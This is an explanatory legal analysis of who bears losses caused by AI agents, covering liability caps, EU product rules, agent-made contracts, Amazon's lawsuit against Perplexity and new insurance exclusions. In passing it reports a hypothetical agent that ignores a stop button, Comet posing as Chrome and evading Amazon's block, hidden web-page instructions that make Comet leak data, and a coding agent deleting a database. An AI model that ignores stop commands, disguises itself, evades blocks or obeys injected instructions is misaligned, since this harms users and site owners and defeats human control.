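The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, found no case in which a defendant had succeeded with this argument, so the law mostly prevents a defence that courts were already likely to reject. The analysis cites *Moffatt* as an attempt and repeats a news report that attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada, but the phrase was the tribunal member's summary of the airline's position.

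Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system's role. The enacted law expressly preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. If an agent emails a customer's medical details to a stranger, the company that deployed it can't defend itself by arguing that the agent chose to send the email. But the company can argue that the supplier's faulty update caused the error, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the customer typed the wrong address.

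Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim. The law also preserves other defences, which would include a liability cap if the plaintiff is a customer that agreed to one. If the manufacturer sued its supplier in California over the $400,000 payment, the supplier could not blame the agent's autonomy but could still rely on the $60,000 cap.

### When a cap must be reasonable: English law

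Courts in most countries enforce liability caps between businesses, but the exceptions differ widely. In England the main exceptions come from the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*. Nobody can use a contract to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. For other losses, a limit on liability for negligence must be reasonable. A limit on liability for breach of contract must also be reasonable when the customer deals on the supplier's written standard terms.

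Under section 11, the term must have been "a fair and reasonable one" to include, given what the parties knew or should have known when they made the contract, not how fair the result looks after an accident. If the supplier has limited its liability to a fixed sum, the judge must also consider the supplier's resources and whether it could have insured itself. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 11 in essence* notes that the party relying on the term must prove it was reasonable.

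Schedule 2 of the Act, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Schedule 2 "Guidelines" for application of reasonableness test*, adds factors such as the parties' bargaining strength, whether the customer could have bought elsewhere without a similar term, and whether the customer knew or should have known about the term. The schedule was written for contracts that supply goods, but judges apply its factors more widely. The second factor could help customers of AI agents, because a buyer that finds a similar cap in every supplier's terms has little choice.

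The leading software case is *St Albans v ICL*. The council of St Albans, an English city, bought a program from International Computers Limited (ICL) to administer a local tax. An error overstated the number of taxpayers, so the council set the tax too low and overpaid the county council. ICL's standard terms capped its liability at £100,000, but the trial judge awarded the council £1,314,846 in 1994, according to the appeal judgment (BAILII, 1996).

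Mondaq's *IT Companies and the Case of St Albans v ICL* explains that the judge considered the cap unreasonably low. ICL had not justified the amount, for instance by citing the cost of insurance, according to the case note *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd*. ICL was a large company with £50 million of product liability cover. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on the cap but reduced the damages because the council could recover part of its loss from local taxpayers.

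A $60,000 cap on a $400,000 loss covers twice the proportion that ICL's cap did, but the supplier would also be asked how it chose the figure. "One year's fees" is easy to calculate but has no obvious connection to the likely loss or the price of insurance.

Later cases have been more favourable to suppliers. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), a computer retailer claimed about £5.5 million over a failed software system. The contract capped liability at roughly the £105,000 the retailer had paid, and the Court of Appeal enforced the cap. SCL's *The Rebirth of Limited Liability Clauses?*, an early comment from a society for technology lawyers, notes that Watford's own sales terms contained a similar exclusion and that Sanderson had promised to use its best endeavours. vLex's *Allocating Risk In IT Contracts* finds that courts have become much more reluctant to interfere in agreements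 between experienced businesses. A small firm that clicked "accept" on a supplier's terms has a better case against a cap than a bank whose lawyers negotiated the contract.

Many customers can't use the Act. It does not apply where English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it. An English company that accepts a contract under California law also loses the Act's protection, unless the supplier chose that law wholly or mainly to avoid the Act.

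### When negligence is gross: New York law

New York courts refuse to let a party use a contract to escape the consequences of its gross negligence, but they apply no general reasonableness test to liability caps between businesses. The leading case, *Sommer v Federal Signal* (1992), arose from a fire in a Manhattan skyscraper. Holmes Protection, which monitored the building's alarm, received the fire signals, but its dispatcher ignored them because an ambiguous phone call had led him to believe the system was out of service. Holmes relied on clauses that excluded or limited its liability. New York's highest court held that the clauses would not protect Holmes if it had been grossly negligent, and left that question for trial.

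Gross negligence is a high standard in this setting. It means reckless indifference to the rights of others, conduct that "smacks" of intentional wrongdoing. Even a deliberate breach may not defeat a limit on damages. In *Metropolitan Life v Noble Lowndes* (1994), a software supplier abandoned a project because it had become unprofitable. The contract's limit had an exception for "willful acts", but the same court read the exception as covering only truly harmful conduct and enforced the limit.

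The court narrowed the rule further in a 2020 case about mortgage securities, *Matter of Part 60 Put-Back Litigation*. It held that gross negligence makes a clause unenforceable if the clause excludes liability entirely or limits it to a nominal sum, but that this does not apply to every clause restricting a party's remedy. A customer that has paid $5,000 in its first month could plausibly argue that a $5,000 cap is nominal beside a $400,000 loss. A $60,000 cap is harder to call nominal, so a court might enforce it even if the supplier had been reckless.

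### An agent that ignores a stop instruction

Suppose the manufacturer's finance manager notices a strange payment at 10 a.m. and presses the agent's stop button. According to the supplier's documentation, this button halts all payments, and the supplier warrants in the contract that the product matches its documentation. The agent keeps running until 1 p.m. and sends $400,000 to the wrong company. The contract caps liability at $60,000.

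| What happened | English law | New York law |
|---|---|---|
| A fault nobody had seen before defeated a button that the supplier had tested | The supplier owes $400,000 unless it proves the cap reasonable | The cap holds, because this is at most ordinary negligence |
| Thirty customers had reported the same fault, and the supplier kept selling the product without a warning | The same test applies, and the reports count only if they came before the contract | The manufacturer has a good argument for gross negligence, but must also show that the cap is nominal |
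| The manager typed "stop" into a chat window and never used the button | There may be no breach, so the cap may not matter | The same |

The table assumes that each contract falls fully under the law named and that the $400,000 is a direct loss. An English judge can't replace an unreasonable cap with a fairer one, so if the $60,000 cap fails, the supplier owes all the loss the manufacturer can prove.

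New York's test concerns the conduct of the supplier's staff. Software has no attitude to the customer's rights, even if an agent that read the word "stop" and continued may appear reckless. The manufacturer could argue by analogy with *Moffatt* and the Workday ruling that a company is responsible for what its software does, but those decisions attribute an act to a company, not reckless indifference. Evidence that an engineer had read the thirty reports and closed them without action would be far more persuasive.

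The manufacturer would get those reports only through disclosure in a lawsuit or arbitration, unless its contract included audit rights. It should at least have its own record of when the manager pressed the button.

### The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It requires member states to hold makers of defective products liable for certain harms even if the makers were not negligent. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether it comes on a device or through the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

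A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court must consider, among other things, the product's ability to learn after release. The maker remains responsible for defects that arise from later updates under its control. Suppose a warehouse's agent receives a faulty update and opens a loading gate onto a visitor. The visitor could claim from the agent's maker, and possibly from the model provider if the defect was in the model built into the agent.

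The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The Directive eases this burden in ways that matter for AI. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The maker may rebut either presumption.

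No contract term can exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person. An insurer that has compensated the visitor can take over the visitor's claim, also without a cap, unlike in the subrogation claims described earlier, where the insurer took over a business customer's claim and was bound by the customer's cap.

Only individuals can have claims of their own, and only for some kinds of damage:

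| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Purely financial loss, such as a payment to the wrong company |
| Damage to an individual's property, unless it is used only for work | Damage to a factory's machines |
| Loss or corruption of data that an individual does not use for work | PocketOS's deleted booking records |
| | Discrimination or a breach of privacy, on their own |

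The Directive would therefore not have helped Moffatt, who lost money, or Mobley, who alleges discrimination. The lawandkoffee article predicts that "as is" clauses will face a direct challenge under the new rules. That is correct for an injured visitor, but the rules do not help a company whose agent has wasted its money. The makers of a product and its components can still use contracts to divide the cost between themselves, and a product maker may agree not to seek compensation from a small software company whose component caused the harm.

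### Deals that an agent makes

An agent can also cost its deployer money by making a valid contract that the deployer did not want. In the United States, the starting point is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two companies' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The Act defines an electronic agent as an automated means of starting an action or responding to messages without human review. Although the Act was finished in 1999, this definition is broad enough to cover a current AI agent.

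Section 14 removes the objection that nobody at the company was thinking about the deal, but it does not make every deal binding. Other contract law still determines whether there was an offer and an acceptance, what the terms are, and whether a mistake lets one side withdraw. Suppose a vendor's website accepts orders from agents, and the manufacturer's agent orders 10,000 bearings when its staff wanted 1,000. The manufacturer will probably have to pay for 10,000, because it put the agent in a position to place orders and the vendor had no reason to suspect an error. An instruction never to order more than 2,000 would not help the manufacturer if the vendor didn't know about it.

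The Act protects a person who makes a mistake when dealing with a company's electronic agent. If a clerk types 1,000 instead of 100 and the agent gives her no chance to correct it, she can cancel the transaction, provided she reports the error promptly, returns what she received and has not benefited from it. This protection does not cover a company whose own agent made the mistake.

An obvious mistake is harder for the other side to exploit. If the agent offers $90 each for bearings that cost $9, and a salesperson notices the error and quickly accepts, a court may well refuse to enforce the contract. But if software accepts the offer, there may be no person who noticed the error.

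Singapore's highest court faced that problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used a computer program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a lapse by Quoine cut its platform off from outside market prices. The platform then automatically closed some customers' positions by buying the cryptocurrency ether at whatever price was on offer. B2C2's program had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, and sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

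Quoine argued that the customers had traded by mistake. Under Singapore law, a mistake about a contract's terms makes the contract void if the other party actually knew of it. The judges held, by four votes to one, that the trades were binding and that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. The majority found that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the trades. Because the programs could only do what their programmers had told them to, the majority assessed knowledge by looking at what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had added the fallback price as a precaution, not to exploit anyone's error.

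Lord Mance, who dissented, would have allowed the reversal. He thought it enough that any reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test suits a program with fixed rules better than an AI agent. A language model may choose a price that no programmer considered, and the engineers who trained it know nothing about bearings. A court could instead consider what was known by the employee who gave the agent its buying instructions, or by anyone who saw the order before delivery. Lord Mance's approach would be easier to apply because the court would not have to identify the right person and find out what they thought. For now, a deployer can't count on either approach, since Singapore decisions do not bind American or English courts.

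The manufacturer can reduce the risk more cheaply in its purchase contracts. It could agree with each regular vendor that no order above $10,000 is binding until a named employee confirms it. A vendor that signed this clause could not hold the manufacturer to an unconfirmed order for 10,000 bearings, even if both companies' agents had accepted it.

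## Websites that forbid agents: Amazon against Perplexity

An agent that buys parts or compares prices encounters different terms on each website it visits. A manufacturer's lawyers may study the contract with the agent's supplier, but they are unlikely to also read the terms of forty online shops. Some of those shops now forbid agents. Amazon has gone furthest, suing the AI search company Perplexity in November 2025.

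### How a visitor accepts a site's terms

Many sites make visitors tick a box or press "I agree", usually when they open an account, and American courts generally enforce terms accepted this way. Other sites link to their terms at the foot of the page and state that anyone who uses the site accepts them. These terms are much harder to enforce. In *Nguyen v Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to enforce such terms against a customer who had never read them, although the link appeared near the buttons he clicked.

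Agents make consent to a website's terms harder to establish. A person shopping on the site might notice a link to the terms, but a business whose agent does the shopping may see only a confirmation email. If the agent ticks a box to accept the terms, the business will struggle to deny the contract, because American law lets electronic agents form one. If the agent only browses, the site probably has to show that someone at the business knew about the terms.

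An older case about automated software suggests how a site could bind an agent's deployer to its terms. In *Register.com v Verio* (2004), Verio's program sent daily queries to a database of website owners, and each reply came with terms of use. The federal appeals court in New York held that Verio had accepted the terms because it knew about them and kept sending queries. A warning letter could similarly bind a deployer that keeps sending its agent to the site.

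Even when a company has accepted a site's terms, those terms may not cover what its software did. Bright Data, which sells information gathered from the web, collected Facebook and Instagram pages that anyone could open without an account. Meta sued for breach of its terms, which forbid automated collection. In *Meta v Bright Data* (2024), Judge Edward Chen ruled that the terms applied to account holders using Meta's services and did not cover collection by a logged-out visitor, even one that also held accounts. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had collected data while logged in. It dropped the rest of the case a month later.

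Chen was interpreting one company's wording, so his ruling gives agents no general right to collect public data. A site could redraft its terms to cover every visitor, but it would have to prove that logged-out visitors had agreed to them. Shopping agents can seldom avoid the terms by staying logged out, because they usually need an account to place an order.

### The disguised browser

Amazon's Conditions of Use let an agent use the site if it gives its name in every request, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026). The agent must not imitate human typing or solve CAPTCHAs, and it must answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer. It must stop using the site if Amazon tells it to.

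Kaba (2025), writing as Amazon's lawyer in the letter *Demand to Cease and Desist*, says Perplexity first broke Amazon's rules in 2024. Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. When Amazon objected, Perplexity agreed to keep agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms.

In July 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Comet runs on the user's computer, and the Assistant works inside the user's own Amazon account. Perplexity says Comet stores passwords only on the user's device. To shop, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

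Perplexity's agent, Comet, identified itself to Amazon as Google Chrome. Amazon detected the agent in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that a Perplexity executive then denied that Comet was an agent. Amazon also alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August and that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version of Comet that got past it.

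Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute, both of which penalise access to computers without permission. Amazon cited its Conditions of Use as evidence that Perplexity lacked permission, but did not sue for breach of them. It asked the court to keep Perplexity's agents out, order the destruction of the data they had obtained, and award damages, including punitive damages.

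Perplexity replied that the Assistant acts on the user's instructions, so it should have the same permission the user has to shop in her own account. On appeal, the company compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details. The comparison is fair on permission, but Safari doesn't choose which product to buy or identify itself to websites as Chrome.

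### The rulings so far

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's store while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit had suspended the order before it took effect.

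On 4 August three appeal judges threw out the order. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the federal statute required Amazon to prove that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers, because the user's browser requests each page from Amazon, and Perplexity's servers only receive pictures of the page and return instructions. They concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant as a tool. The California claim failed for the same reason.

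The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). But they limited the decision to these statutes and the evidence in this case, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as a tort (a civil wrong other than a breach of contract). They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users.

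Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court, which Constantin describes as relying on contract law instead of hacking law (*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also accuses Perplexity in the complaint of misleading the appeals court. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers connect to the store directly, it will undermine the factual basis of the August ruling.

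That ruling protects agent suppliers better than it protects the businesses that use their agents. If the user is the one who accesses the site, a statutory claim would have to target the user. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring the same claims against Perplexity's customers. The answer may depend partly on where the agent runs:

| How the agent reaches the site | Do the site's terms apply? | Who accesses the site under the statutes? |
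|---|---|---|
| It reads public pages without logging in | Only if they cover logged-out visitors and the business knew of them | Probably the business, but public pages may need no permission |
| It works in the business's account, on the business's computer | Almost certainly, because the business accepted them when it opened the account | The business, on the reasoning of the August ruling |
| It works in the business's account, on the supplier's computer | Almost certainly, for the same reason | Unsettled, because the supplier's machine requests the pages |

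The last row could matter for products such as OpenAI's dots, each of which has a computer of its own.

### What terms can do without a statute

Amazon had good reasons to begin with statutory claims. Its Conditions of Use are a contract with its customers, and Perplexity does not become a party to it just because a customer opens Comet. A claim for breach of contract also normally recovers only proven losses, not punitive damages. A breach of site terms does not by itself violate the federal statute. The Ninth Circuit held this in *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016), but found that Power had violated the statute by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked it. Amazon likewise sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter and blocked it before suing.

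Amazon may still have a contract claim. Perplexity managed its own Amazon accounts in 2024 and probably accepted the Conditions of Use when it opened them. It might answer, as Bright Data did, that those terms do not cover what it does outside its own accounts. Perplexity's promise to keep agents out of the store may be a better basis for the claim, but Amazon would have to show that the promise was a binding agreement and not just a concession made during a dispute. Amazon could also claim that Perplexity committed a tort by inducing customers to break their contracts with Amazon.

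A site that can rely only on its terms, and not on a statute, can therefore sue its own customers more easily than the company whose agent they use. Few retailers would want to, because each customer causes only a tiny loss and is someone the retailer hopes to sell to. Technical blocks cost less than lawsuits. Amazon has also used its robots.txt file, a public list of instructions for automated visitors, to ask some of OpenAI's software to stay away. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that such files are not legally binding.

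eBay wrote its objection into its user agreement. Since 20 February 2026 the agreement has listed "buy-for-me agents" among the automated tools that need eBay's express permission, along with any process that tries to place orders "without human review". A business might hope to comply by letting the agent find a part and having an employee press the button. That would deal with the words about orders, but the same clause restricts automated access for any purpose, so the search itself could still be a breach.

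Amazon's published rule is less strict than eBay's, since an agent that identifies itself may use the site without prior permission. But Amazon can withdraw this access at any time. On 20 September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon told customers in a popup that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use. The popup should help Amazon in any later dispute, because a customer who has seen it can hardly claim not to know the rule.

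### Security or competition

Amazon has a real security concern. Between August and October 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave and the security firm LayerX found several serious flaws in Comet. Some let instructions hidden in a web page make the agent reveal private data. An agent inside a customer's account can see addresses and past orders and spend money. If Amazon knows which orders came from an agent, it can look for unusual patterns and warn customers when researchers find a flaw.

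This is a strong argument for making agents identify themselves, but Amazon's method is easy to defeat. The agent puts its name in a line of text, which a criminal's agent can leave out. PPC Land mentions a stronger method, from the internet company Cloudflare, that uses cryptographic signatures an impostor can't forge.

Security is a weaker explanation for refusing agents that do identify themselves. Amazon's advertising business earned $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest bearing may never display the sponsored ones. Amazon also has a rival assistant, which it put into the store's search bar in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Its complaints about Muse mix security and commercial motives. It says that the agent does not identify itself and appears to store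 customers' login details, which Meta denies being able to see, and that agents bypass the personalised parts of Amazon's pages.

Amazon replies that a business may choose its partners. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a delivery app sells the restaurant's food to its own customers, whereas Comet acts for someone who already has an Amazon account. A better test of Amazon's motives would be whether it would admit any agent that passed a published security check, which its own assistant also had to pass. The Conditions of Use include no such check, and even an agent that follows every rule must leave when Amazon tells it to. Amazon probably requires agents to identify themselves for security reasons, but competition is much of the reason it keeps the power to exclude them.

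### What a purchasing agent's deployer risks

The most likely consequence is blocked access. If the manufacturer's agent orders spare parts from one large site and that site blocks it on a Friday night, the parts don't arrive and a machine may stand idle. The agent's supplier may release an update that evades the block, as Perplexity did. The manufacturer has reason to be wary of such an update, because a court could treat continued access after a block as a sign that the manufacturer knew it had no permission.

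A closed account would do more harm, because the manufacturer could lose its order history and any credit the site had extended, while still owing the price of what the agent had already bought. According to ConductAtlas, Amazon's general licence covers only personal and non-commercial use and prohibits collecting product listings and prices, and Amazon may terminate accounts that exceed it. An employee who uses an agent with a personal account to compare the prices of bearings could break all of these rules. A manufacturer that also sells on Amazon has more at stake, because a separate policy has required sellers' software to identify itself as well since March 2026.

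Amazon is unlikely to sue a customer over a few purchases. It put its losses from Perplexity at more than $260,000, much of it spent on tracing the agent and building defences. A single customer's orders would rarely cause even the $5,000 loss that the federal statute requires. A company that collects millions of prices for resale is a more plausible target. If Amazon did pursue an ordinary customer, the terms in force since 14 August 2026 would require individual arbitration for most disputes.

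The manufacturer would probably bear any of these losses itself under supplier terms like OpenAI's. The safest course is to get written permission from the few sites where the agent spends most of the money, and to let the agent use other sites only if it identifies itself.

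## The 2026 generative AI exclusions in general liability insurance

When a supplier's terms leave a loss with the deployer, the deployer may turn to its insurer. Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent tells a visiting technician that a running machine is switched off, and the technician loses a finger. An ordinary general liability policy covers bodily injury to outsiders, whatever software was involved. The manufacturer's insurer would probably have to pay, even if it never asked about AI agents when setting the premium. This is known as silent cover, and in 2026 many American insurers prepared to end it.

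Insurers have several reasons to dislike covering AI agents under policies that don't mention them. A manufacturer's premium reflects risks such as forklifts and wet floors, so the insurer has collected nothing extra for the agent. The insurer also can't measure its exposure, because it doesn't know which of its customers use agents. When a loss occurs, the two sides may have to litigate over wording that nobody wrote with AI in mind. Trout and colleagues add that insurers learn little from these AI claims, because they are scattered among departments that handle different kinds of policy.

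Insurers also worry about accumulation, where one fault leads to many claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective run, leading to thousands of identical claims. Lyons compares this risk to "silent cyber" about twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by adding exclusions and creating a separate market for cyber insurance.

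Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. They cite the 2026 edition of a fact sheet from Aon, a large insurance broker that employs three of their co-authors. They list 31 December 2025 as the date they consulted it, which is before the date of the estimate, so one of the dates may be wrong. The previous edition, Aon's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in 2025* (2025), was a guide to good practice for law, accounting and other professional firms, not a survey of insurers.

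Trout and colleagues give no method for the estimate. An exact calculation would be difficult, because insurers that don't ask about agents can't add up their exposure to them. The figure is more useful as an informed judgement that nearly all cover was silent on AI. That is plausible, because only a handful of insurers had begun to sell cover that names AI. The estimate does not mean that 90% of policies would pay for an agent's mistakes.

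### Three optional endorsements

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms on which most American general liability policies are based. ISO published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025, and insurers could attach them to policies from January 2026 (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The exclusions are optional, so an insurer can add one to every policy, only to the policies of customers it considers risky, or to none.

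The standard policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", a list of wrongs that includes defamation and invasion of privacy. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of independent insurance agents, describes what each endorsement removes when the harm arises out of generative AI:

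| Endorsement | Where an insurer can attach it | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability cover | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability cover | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

CG 35 08 would matter if the manufacturer had sold a bracket that later broke because an AI-written specification named the wrong steel.

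All three endorsements define generative AI as a machine-based system or model that has learned from data and can create content or responses, including but not limited to text, images, audio, video and computer code. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a language model used only to sort invoices into folders still meets it, because the model is able to generate text.

Trout and colleagues consider the definition workable for an exclusion but object that it treats two different risks alike. It puts a program that drafts a paragraph and waits for a person to read it in the same category as an agent that plans and carries out a series of actions. The word "responses" is also unclear. The vision system in Lyons's example produces only a pass or a fail. If a court decided this was not a "response", CG 40 47 would not exclude the thousands of identical claims that worry insurers.

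The definition also does not depend on who owns or operates the AI. Analysts at Insuraviews, which tracks insurers' filings with state regulators, expect this to give the exclusions a "broad sweep" when policyholders make claims, according to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. A manufacturer that has banned AI from its offices might still lose coverage if an outside designer used AI to draw a part.

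### An injury, an email and a payment

The endorsements affect three typical agent failures very differently:

| Loss | No AI exclusion | With CG 40 47 | With CG 40 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tells a technician that a running machine is off, and he is hurt | Probably covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| The agent emails other firms that a parts vendor is a fraud, and the vendor sues | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
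| The agent sends $400,000 to the wrong company | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The technician works for another company. If he were the manufacturer's employee, he would normally claim under workers' compensation insurance, and the general liability policy would not apply.

An insurer may refuse to cover a loss involving generative AI even if a person reviewed the AI's output. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a guide from an insurance broker, gives the example of an AI-assisted drawing with an error that contributes to a structural failure. Even if staff reviewed and approved the drawing, the insurer may argue that the loss arose out of generative AI. A manufacturer that pays an engineer to check every instruction could therefore face the same exclusion as one that checks nothing. Insuraviews' analysts expect some insurers to restore cover for AI use that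 a customer discloses and can have audited, which would reward careful customers.

The defamatory email matters more for an office agent, because much of its work is writing to people. CG 40 48 removes the coverage that a business using such an agent is most likely to need, even though it may look like the milder version of the exclusion. The manufacturer would lose coverage for its legal defense as well as for any settlement, since a general liability insurer normally pays for both. Even a weak defamation claim can be expensive to defend.

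General liability insurance was unlikely to cover the mistaken payment even before the exclusions, because the payment hurt nobody and damaged no physical object. PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its database, would have had a similar problem, because the standard policy does not treat electronic data as tangible property. Jake Moffatt's loss from Air Canada's chatbot was also purely financial. The ISO endorsements greatly change coverage for an agent that writes to outsiders or directs people around machinery, but change very little for one that only pays invoices.

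### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy. The trade publication Carrier Management reports that Berkley introduced it in 2025 for professional liability, directors and officers, and fiduciary liability insurance. Directors and officers insurance covers lawsuits against a company's leaders over how they ran it. Fiduciary liability insurance covers claims over the management of staff benefits such as pensions.

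Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* quotes Berkley's definition of AI, which closely resembles the one in the EU's AI Act. Berkley's definition includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, so it would cover a credit-scoring model even though the model generates no text. The exclusion also covers use by "any person or entity", so it can apply when a customer or a stranger used the AI.

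Berkley excludes some losses even when the policyholder may not have used AI, such as losses from failing to notice that someone else's content was AI-generated. The law firm Lathrop GPM says similar exclusions can also apply to chatbot statements, inadequate staff training on AI, and what a company tells investors about its AI plans. A company that described its use of agents too optimistically could therefore lose cover for a resulting shareholder lawsuit.

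This exclusion could hurt a deployer more than the ISO endorsements do. If the manufacturer sued its supplier over the $400,000 payment, and the supplier's professional liability policy contained Berkley's wording, the supplier would have to pay for its own defence and any settlement. Even if the manufacturer had negotiated a $1 million liability cap, the supplier might not have the money to pay that much.

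A bookkeeping firm that has started using agents on its clients' accounts could more easily overlook a new AI exclusion when renewing its professional liability policy than an AI company could. Its clients might also miss the exclusion, because a certificate showing $5 million of professional liability cover may not mention it. Gallagher describes the same problem in construction, where many project owners still assume that a standard general liability policy gives broad protection.

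Berkley's exclusion applies to "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a plaintiff can endanger the defendant's insurance coverage just by alleging in the complaint that AI was used. A careful plaintiff might leave out that allegation, because an insured defendant is easier to collect from.

Other insurers have written their own versions. Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog, quotes wording from Hamilton Insurance Group that excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI and names ChatGPT among its examples.

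### How far "arising out of" reaches

The ISO endorsements exclude coverage for harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that many American courts read broadly. In the leading New York case, *Mount Vernon v Creative Housing* (1996), a person assaulted in an apartment building sued the owner for failing to keep it safe. The owner's policy excluded claims "based on" assault, and New York's highest court saw no significant difference between that phrase and "arising out of". It held that the exclusion applied, even though the owner was accused only of carelessness, because there would have been no claim but for the assault.

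The Texas Supreme Court also treated "arising out of" as a but-for test in *Utica v American Indemnity* (2004), and contrasted it with "due to", which requires a closer connection. South Carolina's highest court took a view more favorable to policyholders in *McPherson v Michigan Mutual* (1993), holding that "arising out of" in an exclusion means "caused by".

Another rule favours policyholders more generally. Jones Day points out that courts expect exclusions to be clear and interpret them narrowly. The insurer normally also has to prove that an exclusion applies. A judge in a new case would have to reconcile this rule with the wide reading of the phrase, and the outcome could differ between states when AI played only a small part:

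| What the AI did | "But for" reading | "Caused by" reading |
|---|---|---|
| Told the technician that a running machine was off | Excluded | Excluded |
| Put a wrong figure in a drawing that an engineer checked and approved | Probably excluded | Uncertain, because the engineer's mistake may count as the cause |
| Scheduled the visit on which the technician slipped on spilled oil | The insurer could try the argument, but few judges would accept it | Covered |
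| Wrote the invoice after the visit | Covered | Covered |

Under a literal but-for test, the insurer would also win the third case, because the technician would not have been near the oil if the agent had chosen another day. That result would be absurd for a business whose agent schedules everything, and a court would have good reason to require a closer connection.

Rosanes warns that a contractor who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job could lose cover for a later claim on that project. Matt Levin, head of research at the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, says more cautiously in the same article that the exclusion could apply if the AI's work "contributes to a later claim". For example, a floor might collapse partly because an AI estimate included too little steel, but not because it overpriced the paint.

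Lawyers expect disputes over these facts. Jones Day predicts that insurers will use broad wording to refuse traditional claims that involved AI only incidentally, and Lathrop GPM expects more refusals where AI played any part, "however small". Both firms were advising policyholders, who are more likely to hire a lawyer if they expect a dispute. But the prediction is reasonable, because an insurer facing a $3 million injury claim has a strong motive to look for evidence that a chatbot was involved.

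Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* identifies a deeper disagreement over whether cover should depend on the technology or on the legal nature of the claim. Cover has usually depended on the claim. For example, a discrimination lawsuit belongs under employment practices insurance whether a manager or a program rejected the applicant. An AI exclusion makes cover depend on the technology instead. If two technicians suffered the same injury after receiving the same false instruction, one from a person and the other from an AI agent, their chances of being paid could differ.

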